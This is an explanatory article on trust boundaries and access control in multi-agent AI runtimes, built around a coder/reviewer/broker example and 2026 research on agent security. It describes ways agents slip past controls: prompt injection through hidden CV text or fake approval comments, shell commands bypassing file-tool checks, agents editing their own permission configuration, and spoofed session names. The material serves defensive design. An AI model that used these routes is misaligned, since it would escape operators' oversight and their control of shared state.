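# Trust boundaries and sources of authority in multi-agent software runtimes

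## What is a trust boundary in a multi-agent runtime?

A multi-agent runtime is software that runs several AI agents that work on the same files, memory, code or task lists. It starts the agents, passes messages between them, runs the tools they call and stores the data they share. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, the runtime carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input.

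A trust boundary separates parts of a system that hold different authority, so the runtime must check any request that crosses it. An agent crosses a trust boundary when it edits the list that every other agent takes work from, but not when it edits its own scratch file. Most of the vocabulary for this problem dates from the 1970s, when many people began running programs on shared computers and designers had to decide whose programs could change whose data.

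### What the runtime does

A language model by itself only produces text. When the text contains a tool call, such as a request to write a file, the runtime parses it, finds the matching tool, runs that tool and returns the output to the model. Any check has to happen after the runtime parses the call and before the tool changes anything.

Many runtimes check little at that point. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with operating systems in *Ring-0 by Default*, named after the most privileged level of a processor. They found that, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the person who started the program, whether the output follows from that person's request, a web page or a downloaded extension. Approval prompts and sandboxes (enclosures that limit what a program can reach) narrow this authority at the agent's outer edge but add no lower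 level of privilege inside the agent.

A runtime starts a sub-agent by opening a new model session with its own instructions and tools, and later passes the sub-agent's result back to the parent. The runtime's designer decides which permissions the new session gets. In experiments on three command-line products (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), Li and colleagues found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions. If an operator of one of these products splits a job among five sub-agents, each one therefore still has all of the parent's permissions.

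An agent writes to a shared store through an ordinary tool call, but other agents will later read what it wrote. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) distinguish systems whose agents share state as equals from hierarchical systems, in which one agent assigns subtasks and collects the results. They warn that a faulty or hostile result can cascade from agent to agent.

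### A running example

The running example has four parties. The operator is a person who configures a small software project and is accountable for it. A coder agent writes code. A reviewer agent reads the coder's proposals and approves or rejects them. A broker, an ordinary program with no model inside, starts the two agents, passes their messages and carries out every change they request to shared state.

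They share a task list, the main branch of the code repository (the version that everyone else builds on) and the runtime's configuration file, which states what tools and rights each agent has. The intended rights are these:

| Party | Task list | Main branch | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Create, change or delete any task | Merge or revert any change | Change |
| Broker | Record changes that the rules allow | Merge a change that the reviewer has approved | Read only |
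| Coder agent | Update the status of its own tasks | Propose a change from its own branch | None |
| Reviewer agent | Record a verdict on a task under review | Approve or reject a proposal | None |

Neither agent can complete a merge alone, and the broker cannot rewrite the file that sets its own rules.

### Who is asking, what they may do, and what they can reach

Each row of the table describes a principal. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations, and hence as the unit of accountability. If the coder and the reviewer run under one account with one key, they are a single principal to the repository, and no one can tell from its log which agent approved a change.

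Authority is the right to cause a change, which is different from the ability to request one. The coder's model can output "merge this into main" at any time, but that output does not by itself cause a merge. A credential is a key, token or certificate that proves a principal's identity or carries a right. The enforcement point, which is the broker in the example, is the component outside the model that allows or refuses the change.

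The broker's decision has two parts. Authentication verifies who is making the request, and authorization determines what that principal may do. Either can fail while the other works. When Li and colleagues placed a forged record in a saved session and resumed the session, all three products loaded the record as a message from the user. This is an authentication failure, though a limited one, because the forger needs write access to the user's files. If the broker correctly identified the coder but let it merge its own work, that would be an authorization failure.

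File modes and sandboxes provide isolation, which limits what a program can reach regardless of what it requests. An agent on a machine with no network route to the repository cannot push code there, even with a valid key. Complete isolation, as Saltzer and Schroeder define it, separates principals so that no information or control can flow between them. Agents that share a task list cannot be completely isolated because they need access to the same state. Rules for writing that state determine finer permissions, such as whether the coder may change a task's priority as well as its status.

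### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege, as Saltzer and Schroeder formulated it, is that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of rights the job requires. This mainly reduces the blast radius, which is everything a compromised or mistaken agent could damage with its access. It also shortens the investigation after a misuse, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

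The principle is harder to apply to agents than to conventional applications. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions before anyone installs it, whereas an agent learns its purpose from a user's instruction. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is done. The minimal rights would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but not access the rest of GitLab or of the user's browser session. If the user then requests a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different rights. By then its input contains text from the issue page, which a stranger may have written, so software that infers the new rights from that input may infer the ones the stranger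 wants the agent to have.

Fixed roles can still provide much of the benefit. In the example, no coding task requires the coder to edit the configuration file, so the operator can withhold that right without predicting tomorrow's tasks.

### The reference monitor

How well an enforcement point works depends on where it sits and how it is built. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the standard test for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had aimed to keep outsiders off the machine, but Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run any program. An agent under an attacker's influence is in much the same position.

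The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use a program, a device or data with a list of what the requester may do. The list can take the form of an access matrix, with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the permitted operations in the cells. The table above is an informal one. Anderson required three things of the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the check can remove it.
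- The system must invoke it every time. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that the other two requirements hold.

Anderson then applied the test to a machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system could not itself pass as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify, and several teams had already broken into it.

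Current agent products fail in a similar way. Li and colleagues found that individual tools do their own access checks, so a file write that the file tool refuses succeeds through the shell, which runs arbitrary commands. If the coder in the example had a shell on the machine that stores the main branch, and an account with write access to the branch, it could bypass the broker's rules by writing to the branch directly.

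Papers disagree about where to put the monitor. *Causality Laundering* (2026) runs its monitor, ARM, in a separate process as the only route between the model and its tools. Each call passes through four layers of deterministic rules, and any layer can block it. This meets the three requirements as long as no other route exists. *Kairos* (2026) objects that a monitor at this level observes only the actions that an agent declares, and instead places its monitor on the host machine, through which all input and output must pass. *Tether* (2026) notes that earlier monitors for agents rely on structured requests with a known meaning and an explicit target, whereas terminal commands are often ambiguous. Rules about individual keystrokes or clicks are brittle, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, while rules about broad intentions may be impossible for software to enforce. The broker avoids much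 of this trouble by offering only a few operations, each with a plain meaning, but only if isolation closes every other path.

### The confused deputy

A monitor can check every request and still permit the wrong one if a program with its own rights makes the request for somebody else. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this fault its name and describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

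Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff had given it a licence to write files in that directory. The company's billing file was also in SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system opened the file, and the compiler wrote over the billing records.

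Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found that none was adequate. The compiler could not reject every file outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not reject everything in SYSX, because some users had legitimate access there. Blocking only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone granted the compiler its licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its invoker and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write.

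His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and authorizes its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write the output using only that capability, so a user with no right to the billing file could not supply one for it.

The broker is the same kind of deputy. Suppose the coder asks it to save a test log and gives the task list's location as the destination. If the broker opens that location with its own rights, it overwrites the task list, which the coder could not change directly. The coder cannot use this method to overwrite the configuration file, because the broker can only read that file.

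### Why a model cannot judge its own rights

Unlike Hardy's compiler, a language model does not keep the user's data apart from its own instructions. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that causes the agent to follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which data sent to a database runs as a command. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A model cannot enforce that separation because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David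 C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and expects the risk to remain.

In the running example, the coder's proposal might contain a comment from an attacker claiming that the operator has already approved it. The reviewer has the right to approve proposals, but if its model also decides when to use that right, the comment becomes part of the evidence for the decision. A rule in the reviewer's instructions is more text in the same input, and Li and colleagues conclude that rules in a prompt meet none of Anderson's three requirements.

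Training can help models resist such text more often. But Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and attackers can search for those failures. Designers also cannot forbid a model to act on what it reads, since an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. As a compromise, many production runtimes use a separate model to review commands before they run, according to *Tether*. This catches some errors, but the permission monitor that Li and colleagues tested received text that the agent controlled, which could let an attacker direct text at the monitor too.

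Vetting an agent in advance does not solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues prove that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate a fixed set of permissions. They consider an agent that simulates an arbitrary program and deletes the system's root directory only if that program halts. A perfect vetting procedure could therefore determine whether any program halts, which is known to be impossible. An enforcement point can still refuse the deletion when the request arrives, without predicting it, so the proof is better evidence against prediction than against static permissions, which Shi and colleagues use it to criticize.

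Their other argument, which is harder to answer, is that an agent with permission to read email can use that same permission to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. One response, which David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to lower a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Applied strictly, this rule would remove the reviewer's power to approve, because its whole job is to read other parties' code. The broker cannot make up for a bad verdict from the reviewer. *Agenra* (2026), which describes an authorization system with a formally verified core, states explicitly that its monitor checks that an approval exists and has not already been used, but does not check the reviewer's judgement.

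### Two senses of "secondary credential"

Operators limit the harm from a bad judgement partly through the credentials they hand out. The phrase "secondary credential" has two meanings here. It can mean a derived credential, which is made from an existing one but is narrower or shorter-lived. For example, the broker might hold a key to the whole repository and give the coder a token that works on one branch for one hour. It can also mean a second credential, held separately, that the system requires before it allows a sensitive change. For example, the broker might need the operator's key as well as the reviewer's approval to merge a change to the payment code.

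The derived token reduces what an attacker gains by taking over the coder. It does not stop a reviewer from approving a malicious change that it has the right to approve. The operator's separate key helps in that case, provided no agent can read it.

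## Who may change shared state, and who decides?

A credential carries a right that somebody has already granted. The access matrix lists all such grants, and whoever can edit it can grant every other right in the system.

### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, set out the general form of the matrix that a reference monitor consults. He calls whatever holds a row of rights, such as a user or a running program, a domain. With the four principals of the running example as rows, and the coder's own branch as an extra column, the matrix is:

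| Principal | Task list | Coder's branch | Main branch | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | owner, read, write | owner, read, write | owner, read, write | owner, read, write |
| Broker | read, write | read | read, merge | read |
| Coder agent | read, set status of own tasks | read, write | read, propose | none |
| Reviewer agent | read, record verdict | read | read, approve | none |

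The "set status" and "record verdict" rights each let an agent ask the broker to perform one named operation. Neither agent has a general right to write to the task list or the main branch.

Some rights in Lampson's matrix are rights to change the matrix. A domain with "owner" access to an object can add any right over that object to any row. A domain with "control" over another domain can remove rights from that domain's row. A copy flag on a right lets its holder pass the right on. Lampson notes that if every right could be passed on, nobody could stop an untested subordinate program from giving access away.

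In the running example, the configuration file contains the matrix. If the operator lets the coder edit that file to install a tool it needs, the coder can also add "merge" to its own row. Once the broker reloads the file, the coder can merge work that nobody has reviewed, even though the broker checks every request and applies the current rules correctly. Anyone who can write to this file therefore has the highest authority in the runtime, equivalent to owning every object and controlling every principal, regardless of what the other cells contain.

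Indirect access is enough to change shared state. Multics, a time-sharing system, kept each file's access list in the directory containing it, so anyone who could modify a directory could give themselves access to everything beneath it. An operator of an agent runtime has to look for similar routes, such as a script that generates the configuration or a backup used to restore it.

Other stored data can act as configuration too. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that a stored preference can silently set a tool call's default arguments. If the reviewer loads a page of team conventions from shared memory each time it starts, any agent that can write to that page can change how the reviewer judges code. Ding and colleagues suggest identifying whether each stored item serves as evidence, a preference, a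 policy, a skill or a commitment that the agent will carry out. Policies and skills need much the same write restrictions as the configuration file.

### Integrity levels

An access matrix can record any set of rights, including a poorly chosen one. Biba's integrity rule, from the 1970s, limits which rights a designer may enter. The designer assigns each object an integrity level based on the harm an improper change could cause, and each subject (a user or running program) a level based on how far people trust it not to make such changes. A subject may not write to an object whose level is higher than its own.

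The strict version has three conditions. Write *i(x)* for the level of *x*:

- A subject *s* may modify an object *o* only if *i(o)* ≤ *i(s)*.
- It may read *o* only if *i(s)* ≤ *i(o)*.
- It may call another subject only if that subject's level is no higher than its own.

The condition on reading prevents indirect damage, in which a trusted program reads bad data and copies it somewhere important. If *s* reads *o₁* and then writes *o₂*, the first two conditions give *i(o₂)* ≤ *i(s)* ≤ *i(o₁)*. The same inequality holds along any chain of reads and writes, so data can never move above its starting level.

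In the running example, the configuration file and the operator would be high, and the task list, the main branch, the broker and the reviewer would be medium. The coder and its branch would be low, because the coder reads web pages and comments from strangers. Biba's rule then correctly stops the coder from writing to the main branch and the broker from writing to the configuration file. But applied strictly, it also prevents the two agents from working together, because it stops the reviewer from reading the coder's branch, which is the reviewer's whole job, and stops the coder from calling the broker.

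A looser version, the low-water mark policy, lets a subject read data of lower integrity, but the subject's level *i(s)* then falls to the data's level *i(o)*. The reviewer could read a proposal but would then lose the right to approve it. David C's rule of lowering a model's privileges has the same result. The subject can regain its level only by starting afresh, which for an agent would mean a new session without the suspect text.

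The ring policy keeps levels fixed and lets subjects read anything, but forbids them to write to or call anything at a higher level. The running example uses this policy, with an exception for calls to the broker. The policy keeps the reviewer useful, but it relies on each subject to check what it reads, which a language model cannot do dependably.

### Controlled procedures and separation of duty

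In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a different approach, drawn from commercial bookkeeping. Their paper prompted a workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Its sponsors included the National Computer Security Center and the main American computing societies.

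In Clark and Wilson's model, users can change important data only by running procedures, and somebody has certified that each procedure takes the data from one valid state to another. The system keeps a list of triples, each naming a user, a procedure and the data on which that user may run it. Every procedure also writes to an append-only log. A procedure that accepts outside input must either turn any input into valid data or reject it. Biba's strict rule has no such way for low-integrity input to become high-integrity data.

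Separation of duty limits which triples the list may contain together. When a company buys something, one employee authorizes the order, another records the delivery and a third pays the invoice, so a false payment requires several people to collude.

The broker can enforce most of the rules about who may change shared state. Its "set status" procedure takes a task number and one word from a fixed list, and rejects everything else. If an attacker's text has misled the coder, the worst the coder can do through this procedure is set a wrong status on one of its own tasks. The merge procedure accepts a proposal only if a principal other than its author has approved it.

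The main branch is harder to protect than the task list, because no procedure can certify that arbitrary new code is valid. Automated tests and the reviewer's verdict are used instead, and both can be wrong. Separation of duty is also weaker between two agents than between two employees. If the coder and the reviewer use the same model and read the same malicious comment, they may well make the same mistake without colluding.

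Clark and Wilson added a rule that no one may run a procedure if they certify it or decide which users may run it. The running example breaks this rule because the operator edits the configuration and can also merge. A project with one human member can hardly avoid this, but a team could let one person change the configuration and another merge.

### Four ways to arrange writing

Designers have four basic arrangements to choose from:

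| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One broker writes for everyone | Changes outside the broker's list of operations | Every write waits for one program, and a fault in that program can damage all the state |
| Each agent writes only its own area | Agents overwriting one another's files | No common version exists until someone combines the areas |
| Agents propose and another party merges | An agent publishing its own work alone | Reviewers spend time, and proposals go out of date while they wait |
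| All agents write and each entry carries its source | Doubt about who wrote an entry | Bad entries stay in the store until someone filters or removes them |

A broker suits data with a fixed structure, such as a task list, because a few operations cover everything the agents need. The operator has to add an operation for each new need and may be tempted to add a general one, such as "write this text to this file". The broker would then have the same problem as Hardy's compiler, which used its own rights to write to files that its users named.

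Lampson analysed an extreme form of separate areas, a "message system" in which each process owns its data, shares nothing, and communicates only through messages. He found that it gave logically complete protection, except that it had no way to stop a runaway process, but that sharing data was inconvenient. A process that wants to share data must know the name of every permitted reader and run code to answer each request, and all the processes must agree on what the messages mean. Agents with separate areas have the same difficulty. A coder and a tester with separate folders cannot damage each other's files, but neither folder contains the current state of the project. Separate areas also don't prevent agents from influencing each other through what they read, since the tester can still act on a false statement in the coder's folder.

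Proposing and merging combines a private area for drafts with controlled access to the common version. It works well for code because version-control tools can show a reviewer exactly what a proposal would change. It works less well for frequent small updates, such as changes to a task's status, because agents would spend more time waiting for reviews than working.

Open writing suits research notes and observations, where contributions from many agents are useful and few entries are critical. The runtime must add the label showing the source, because an agent that writes its own label can write another agent's name. In Lampson's example, process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, and the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The system adds the first number, and the sender cannot change it. Even an accurate label shows only who wrote an entry, not whether the entry is true, so if a web page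 misleads the coder, the coder's false note will still carry the correct name.

One project can use all four arrangements. In the running example, the operator could leave the task list to the broker, give each agent a private scratch folder, require proposals for code, and let both agents add labelled entries to a file of notes. Only the operator should be able to change the configuration file, so none of the four suits it.

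### When a permitted write destroys newer work

An access matrix shows who may write, but not when. Suppose task 12 belongs to the coder and has the status "in progress". The coder reads the task and works on it for ten minutes. Meanwhile, the customer changes the requirements, and the operator sets the task to "on hold". The coder finishes and sets it to "ready for review". The broker accepts the write because the coder has the right to change the status of its own tasks. This overwrites the operator's hold, a problem database designers call a lost update.

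Agents are prone to acting on outdated state because they often take minutes between reading something and acting on it, and during that time the model works from the copy in its input.

A version check prevents the loss. The broker gives each task a version number and raises it by one at every change:

1. The coder reads task 12 at version 7.
2. The operator sets the hold, and the task moves to version 8.
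3. The coder asks the broker to set "ready for review" on condition that the task is still at version 7.
4. The broker finds version 8, refuses the change and returns the current entry.
5. The coder reads about the hold and decides again what to do.

The broker must compare the version and write the new value as one indivisible step, or another change can happen between the two. The alternative is a lock, which stops everyone else from changing the task while the coder works, but an agent that crashes or moves on without releasing it can block the others until the lock expires.

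A version check does not determine whose decision is final. After step 5, the coder could repeat its request with version 8, and the broker would accept it. If only the operator may lift a hold, the broker needs a separate rule to enforce this.

Single version numbers also miss conflicts between items. The coder might mark task 13 as ready because task 12, on which it depends, is finished. If the operator reopens task 12 in the meantime, task 13 still has its old version number and the check succeeds. To catch this, the coder's request must give the version of every item it relied on. The broker must likewise check that the version awaiting the merge is the one the reviewer read, in case the coder added another change to the branch after the approval.

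### Where deployed runtimes draw the line

Three runtimes with published security designs each put the trust boundary in a different place. Their documentation is good evidence of what the developers intended, but not of how well the controls resist attack.

OpenClaw runs assistants that can execute shell commands, edit files and send messages. A central gateway process authenticates callers and applies the rules for tool use. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, one gateway is one trust boundary, suitable for a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent shares that agent's authority over its tools. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

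Boundaries between agents on the same gateway are weak by default. Any unsandboxed agent with tools can read, search and message every other agent's sessions. A sandboxed agent can reach only sessions descended from its own, but unsandboxed agents can still read its transcripts. Operators can restrict this access. The developers close reports that treat the default as a vulnerability, since it follows from having one boundary per gateway.

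OpenClaw also treats anyone who can modify the gateway's configuration or stored state as a trusted operator, as the access matrix implies. But by default, an agent with a shell can run commands on the gateway's machine without an approval prompt. If those commands run under an account that can write to the configuration, the agent can edit its own rules, and OpenClaw's rule would require treating it as a trusted operator too.

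A much smaller open-source project, hyperhive, puts the boundary around each agent. According to its *Security model*, every agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment on a shared machine, and cannot see another agent's container or private files. Inside its container, the agent has full administrator rights and can read its own keys. The developers accept this access and ask how much damage an agent could do by misusing everything within its reach.

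Each agent has its own accounts on the project's code host and chat server, so a misled agent can act there only under its own name. Agents push branches, but the operator merges them and must also approve configuration changes, which wait in a queue. A small helper program performs the few operations that need root rights on the host. In the running example, the coder can change anything in its own workspace but cannot change the matrix. These limits apply only to credentials that hyperhive issues. If the operator gives an agent a GitHub token with broad rights, the agent has all of those rights.

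ZeroClaw has a separate policy for each agent. According to ZeroClaw's *Runtime internals*, the runtime starts from a risk profile and confines the agent to its own workspace folder. It then adds other agents' workspaces to a read-only or read-write list, as configured. The resulting policy is close to one row of an access matrix. Another setting removes the workspace confinement, and an agent with that setting could probably reach the configuration that defines its policy unless the operating system stopped it.

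The read-write list applies to the file-writing tools, the Git tool and shell commands that touch a path. This addresses the fault that Li and colleagues found elsewhere, where the shell would perform a write that the file tool had refused. It works only if the runtime can tell from a command's text which files the command will change, which is often difficult.

ZeroClaw handles memory writes differently depending on how the operator stores memory. With a database, all agents write to one store, and the runtime stamps each entry with the writer's identifier and filters what each agent can recall. With plain text files, each agent writes only to its own files, and the runtime labels entries by author when it combines them for a reader. However, all agents share one store of secrets, so an agent with a narrow file policy may still have access to a broad set of keys.

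### Measurements of governed shared memory

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on persistent agent state and found more research on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it. Two papers from 2026 report measurements of governance, but they cover reading state more thoroughly than writing it.

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a memory service in production use. They built both MemClaw and ArgusFleet, the program that tests it, so they were evaluating their own work, although they published the logs and reported faults in MemClaw.

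Each MemClaw customer is a tenant, whose agents belong to groups called fleets. Every entry records its writer, who may see it, whether it is current and which earlier entry it replaces. When an agent uses its own key, the service identifies the agent from the key and discards any identity the caller supplies, much as in Lampson's message system. An agent at trust level 0 can only read. Level 1 adds writing within its own fleet, level 2 adds reading from other fleets, and level 3 adds writing to them.

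| Concerns | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searches for entries that the searching agent should not see | 72 of 164 returned the entry |
| Reading | Searches for a shared fact by agents in the writer's fleet | 117 of 120 found it |
| Reading | Searches for the same facts by agents in other fleets | 0 of 80 found them |
| Reading | Direct fetches from another fleet at trust level 1, after a repair | 0 of 36 succeeded |
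| Writing | Attempts to store contradictory facts | 206 of 400 refused as near-duplicates |
| Writing | Contradictory pairs in which the service accepted both entries | The newer entry replaced the older in 90 of 90 |
| Writing | Chains of four entries, each derived from the last | 50 of 50 kept the correct writers |

In a clear authorization failure, an agent at trust level 1 fetched an entry from another fleet by giving the entry's identifier. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the request handler checked only the tenant. The developers fixed this within a day. The results of the search tests are harder to interpret, because 44% of forbidden searches succeeded in one test and none in another. An operator would be unwise to rely on the search filter to keep information secret.

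To test contradictions, ArgusFleet wrote pairs of incompatible statements about one fact, such as the region where a service runs. It sent the two statements one after the other in some pairs and at the same time in others. MemClaw compares the text of each new entry with existing entries and refuses to store close matches. "The service runs in region A" and "the service runs in region B" are nearly identical as text, so this filter can reject a correction and keep the outdated entry. Repetitive wording in the test data also caused some of the refusals, and Margalit and colleagues could not separate the two causes.

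When both entries were accepted, the service marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds. This resolves contradictions in favour of the later write, but it is not a substitute for a version check, because the later writer may never have seen the earlier entry.

In these measurements, the median write through the central path took 1.8 seconds, and under heavy load the slowest 1% took more than 19 seconds. Much of that time went to processing each entry so that other agents could find it immediately.

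The study describes MemClaw's design for controlling who may change shared state but does not test its enforcement. None of the experiments attempted a write that the trust levels should have refused. The chains of entries show that MemClaw keeps a writer's name intact in storage, but nobody tried to forge one.

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to entries after they are stored. The system records the sources of every entry, so a summary of a private document stays linked to that document. When an agent derives a new entry from several others, only agents that could read all of them may read the new one. If no agent qualifies, only the writer keeps access.

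For each search, MAP-Graph first removes the entries that the agent may not read, then ranks the rest by relevance multiplied by a trust score. The trust score is the product of factors for the entry's sources, the number of times agents have reworked its text, and the writer's reliability. A poisoned source anywhere in an entry's history multiplies the score by 0.25. A final gate requires a trust score of at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for an ordinary action and 0.85 for a high-risk one. At the default reliability for writers, an entry with a poisoned source can score at most 0.25 × 1.2 × 0.95 = 0.285, where 1.2 is the largest bonus for well-verified sources, so it falls below the threshold even for an answer.

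Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph and seven alternatives on 2,700 synthetic tasks with simulated actions, using a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. MAP-Graph took an impermissible action in 1.52% of tasks, compared with 20.81% for the best alternative. It blocked every unauthorized read the researchers observed, while two alternatives with simpler permission checks let 43% through. Its overall success rate of 94.96% counts any cautious response as a success when the action was not permissible. MAP-Graph chose exactly the right response in 72.70% of tasks.

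Operators need to measure access separately from task outcomes, because outcomes can look better in a system that leaks. In one variation, the researchers removed the permission filter on reading. Success rose to 96.00% and impermissible actions fell to 0.04%, because the agents had more information and the final gate still stopped most misuse. But every observed attempt at an unauthorized read also succeeded.

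These results concern reading and acting. When agents write, MAP-Graph accepts any non-empty entry from any agent in the task and keeps contradictory entries side by side. The filter and the gate depend on trust and permission labels that the benchmark supplies. In a real deployment somebody has to set those labels, and an agent that could edit them could defeat both checks by marking a poisoned source as trustworthy.

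## Can a message from another agent carry authority?

Rules about who may write to shared state do not cover every way an agent can change it. The coder in the running example cannot merge its own work. But if it convinces the reviewer that the operator has already approved a proposal, the broker will merge the proposal without any party exceeding its permissions in the access matrix.

A message can carry evidence of authority, such as a signature the broker can check. Its wording and its sender's name or position among the agents grant no rights, although language models often act as if they did.

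### Delivering, authorizing and requesting

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, describe a multi-agent system with three separate structures:

- The communication graph shows which agents can deliver messages to which others.
- The authorization hypergraph lists, for each protected change, the sets of principals whose joint signatures authorize it. (A hypergraph is a graph whose edges can join any number of points, so each edge here is one such set.)
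- The execution graph shows which agents can request each change, and whether the tool checks a proof of authorization before making it.

In one example, a company's ledger, which the payment agent cannot see, records that nobody has approved a $100 expense claim. A relay agent delivers a signed message stating that the expense is approved. The relay can deliver this message without having access to the payment tool or being one of the three principals who may sign approvals.

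The company requires signatures from any two of the three principals, so an attacker must control at least two of them to produce a valid proof. The payment goes through only if the payment agent then requests it and the tool accepts the proof. In that case, the company pays $100 for an unapproved expense even though every check worked as designed.

As with any reference monitor, the signatures protect the money only if the tool checks them on every route to the payment system.

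### Names and labels are addresses

The runtime uses a session name to decide where to deliver a message, so the name belongs to the communication graph. OpenClaw uses a session key to select the conversation that a message joins. Its developers describe the key as a routing selector, not an authorization token, and close vulnerability reports that assume otherwise. Callers authenticate to the gateway by other means, such as a token or password.

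A token works as proof because other parties cannot easily obtain it. Names are easy to obtain, since agents look them up in lists and include them in messages, and they may not be unique. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Code gained messaging between separate sessions in August 2026. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* explains that users can choose a session's name, and that when two running sessions have the same name, the model adds a short identifier to the address. A user could name a session "operator", and its messages would arrive under that name without any of the operator's rights.

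Claude Code enforces part of this separation in software. A message from another session cannot answer a pending permission prompt, and a command in its text does not run. If acting on the message requires a permission that the receiving session lacks, the user sees the usual prompt. However, the rule against changing configuration at another session's request is an instruction to the model.

These protections are weaker in a session with permission prompts turned off. By default, Claude Code holds messages to such a session until the user approves them, but it delivers them directly if the sender identifies itself as also running without prompts.

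A sender label can help a runtime decide what to allow if the runtime attaches the label itself, as in Lampson's message system. The runtime can then use the label to find the sender's row in the access matrix, which lists the sender's rights.

### Checking a proof

When a change needs approval from someone other than the sender, the message has to include something the tool can verify. For a protected change *x*, let *𝒬ₓ* be the list of qualified signer sets. Let *π* be a proof, and *S(π)* the distinct principals whose authentic signatures it contains. In the check that Zhu and colleagues define, the tool accepts the proof if three conditions hold:

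- Binding: the signatures cover this particular claim, action, object, version and scope.
- Freshness: the proof is within its time limits.
- Qualified signers: at least one set *Q* in *𝒬ₓ* satisfies *Q* ⊆ *S(π)*.

Binding prevents an attacker from using the approval of one expense to claim another. Freshness limits how long anyone can reuse an approval. Because *S(π)* contains distinct principals, two signatures from the same principal count once. The tool verifies the signatures itself, so the result doesn't depend on whether the payment agent accepts the proof.

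The authority cut is the size of the smallest qualified signer set:

*κ(x)* = min |*Q*|, over all *Q* in *𝒬ₓ*

The cut is the smallest number of principals an attacker must compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. It is 1 if a single signature is enough and 2 if the policy requires two of three signatures. If either the finance director alone or any two managers may approve a payment, the cut is still 1, because the attacker only needs to compromise the director.

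The cut is meaningful only if the principals control their credentials independently and honest ones do not sign unsupported claims. If the coder and the reviewer keep their keys in the same folder, an attacker who reads it can sign as both, so a nominal cut of 2 protects no better than a cut of 1. The second condition is hard to meet when the signers are language models, because one misleading comment may persuade both to sign an unsupported claim.

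### Why a valid signature does not make a claim true

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key endorsed a statement. In the reimbursement example, the statement was false because the attacker controlled the signers. It could also be false because an honest signer made a mistake or because the facts changed after signing. A manager might approve an expense at 9:00 and cancel the approval at 9:10. If the proof is valid for an hour, the tool will still accept it at 9:30, because the freshness check covers the proof's age, not the current state of the ledger.

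Some claims can be checked directly. The broker in the running example keeps the record of the reviewer's verdicts, so it should look up the verdict instead of accepting a signed message that reports one. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining authenticated sources, authorization limited to a specific action and an independent check of the facts, but did not test the combination. For a claim such as "this code is safe", there is no record to check, so a signed message is only as reliable as the signer's judgement.

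### How models respond to claims of authority

Zhu and colleagues used synthetic tasks to test four models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each task had two versions that showed the same text to the model making the decision, including a claim that was true in one version and false in the other. The model could request the protected action, choose a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Because no model could tell which version it had, the experiments measure how readily models act on what they are told.

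The researchers first changed the route that a message took through the other agents while keeping the final message, the signing rules and the tool permissions fixed. Across 120 tasks and 12,480 calls, none of the 27 comparisons showed a large effect, which they defined as a difference of at least 10 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. This result is more a control than a finding about trust, because the deciding model saw the same claim each time, with no added description of its route.

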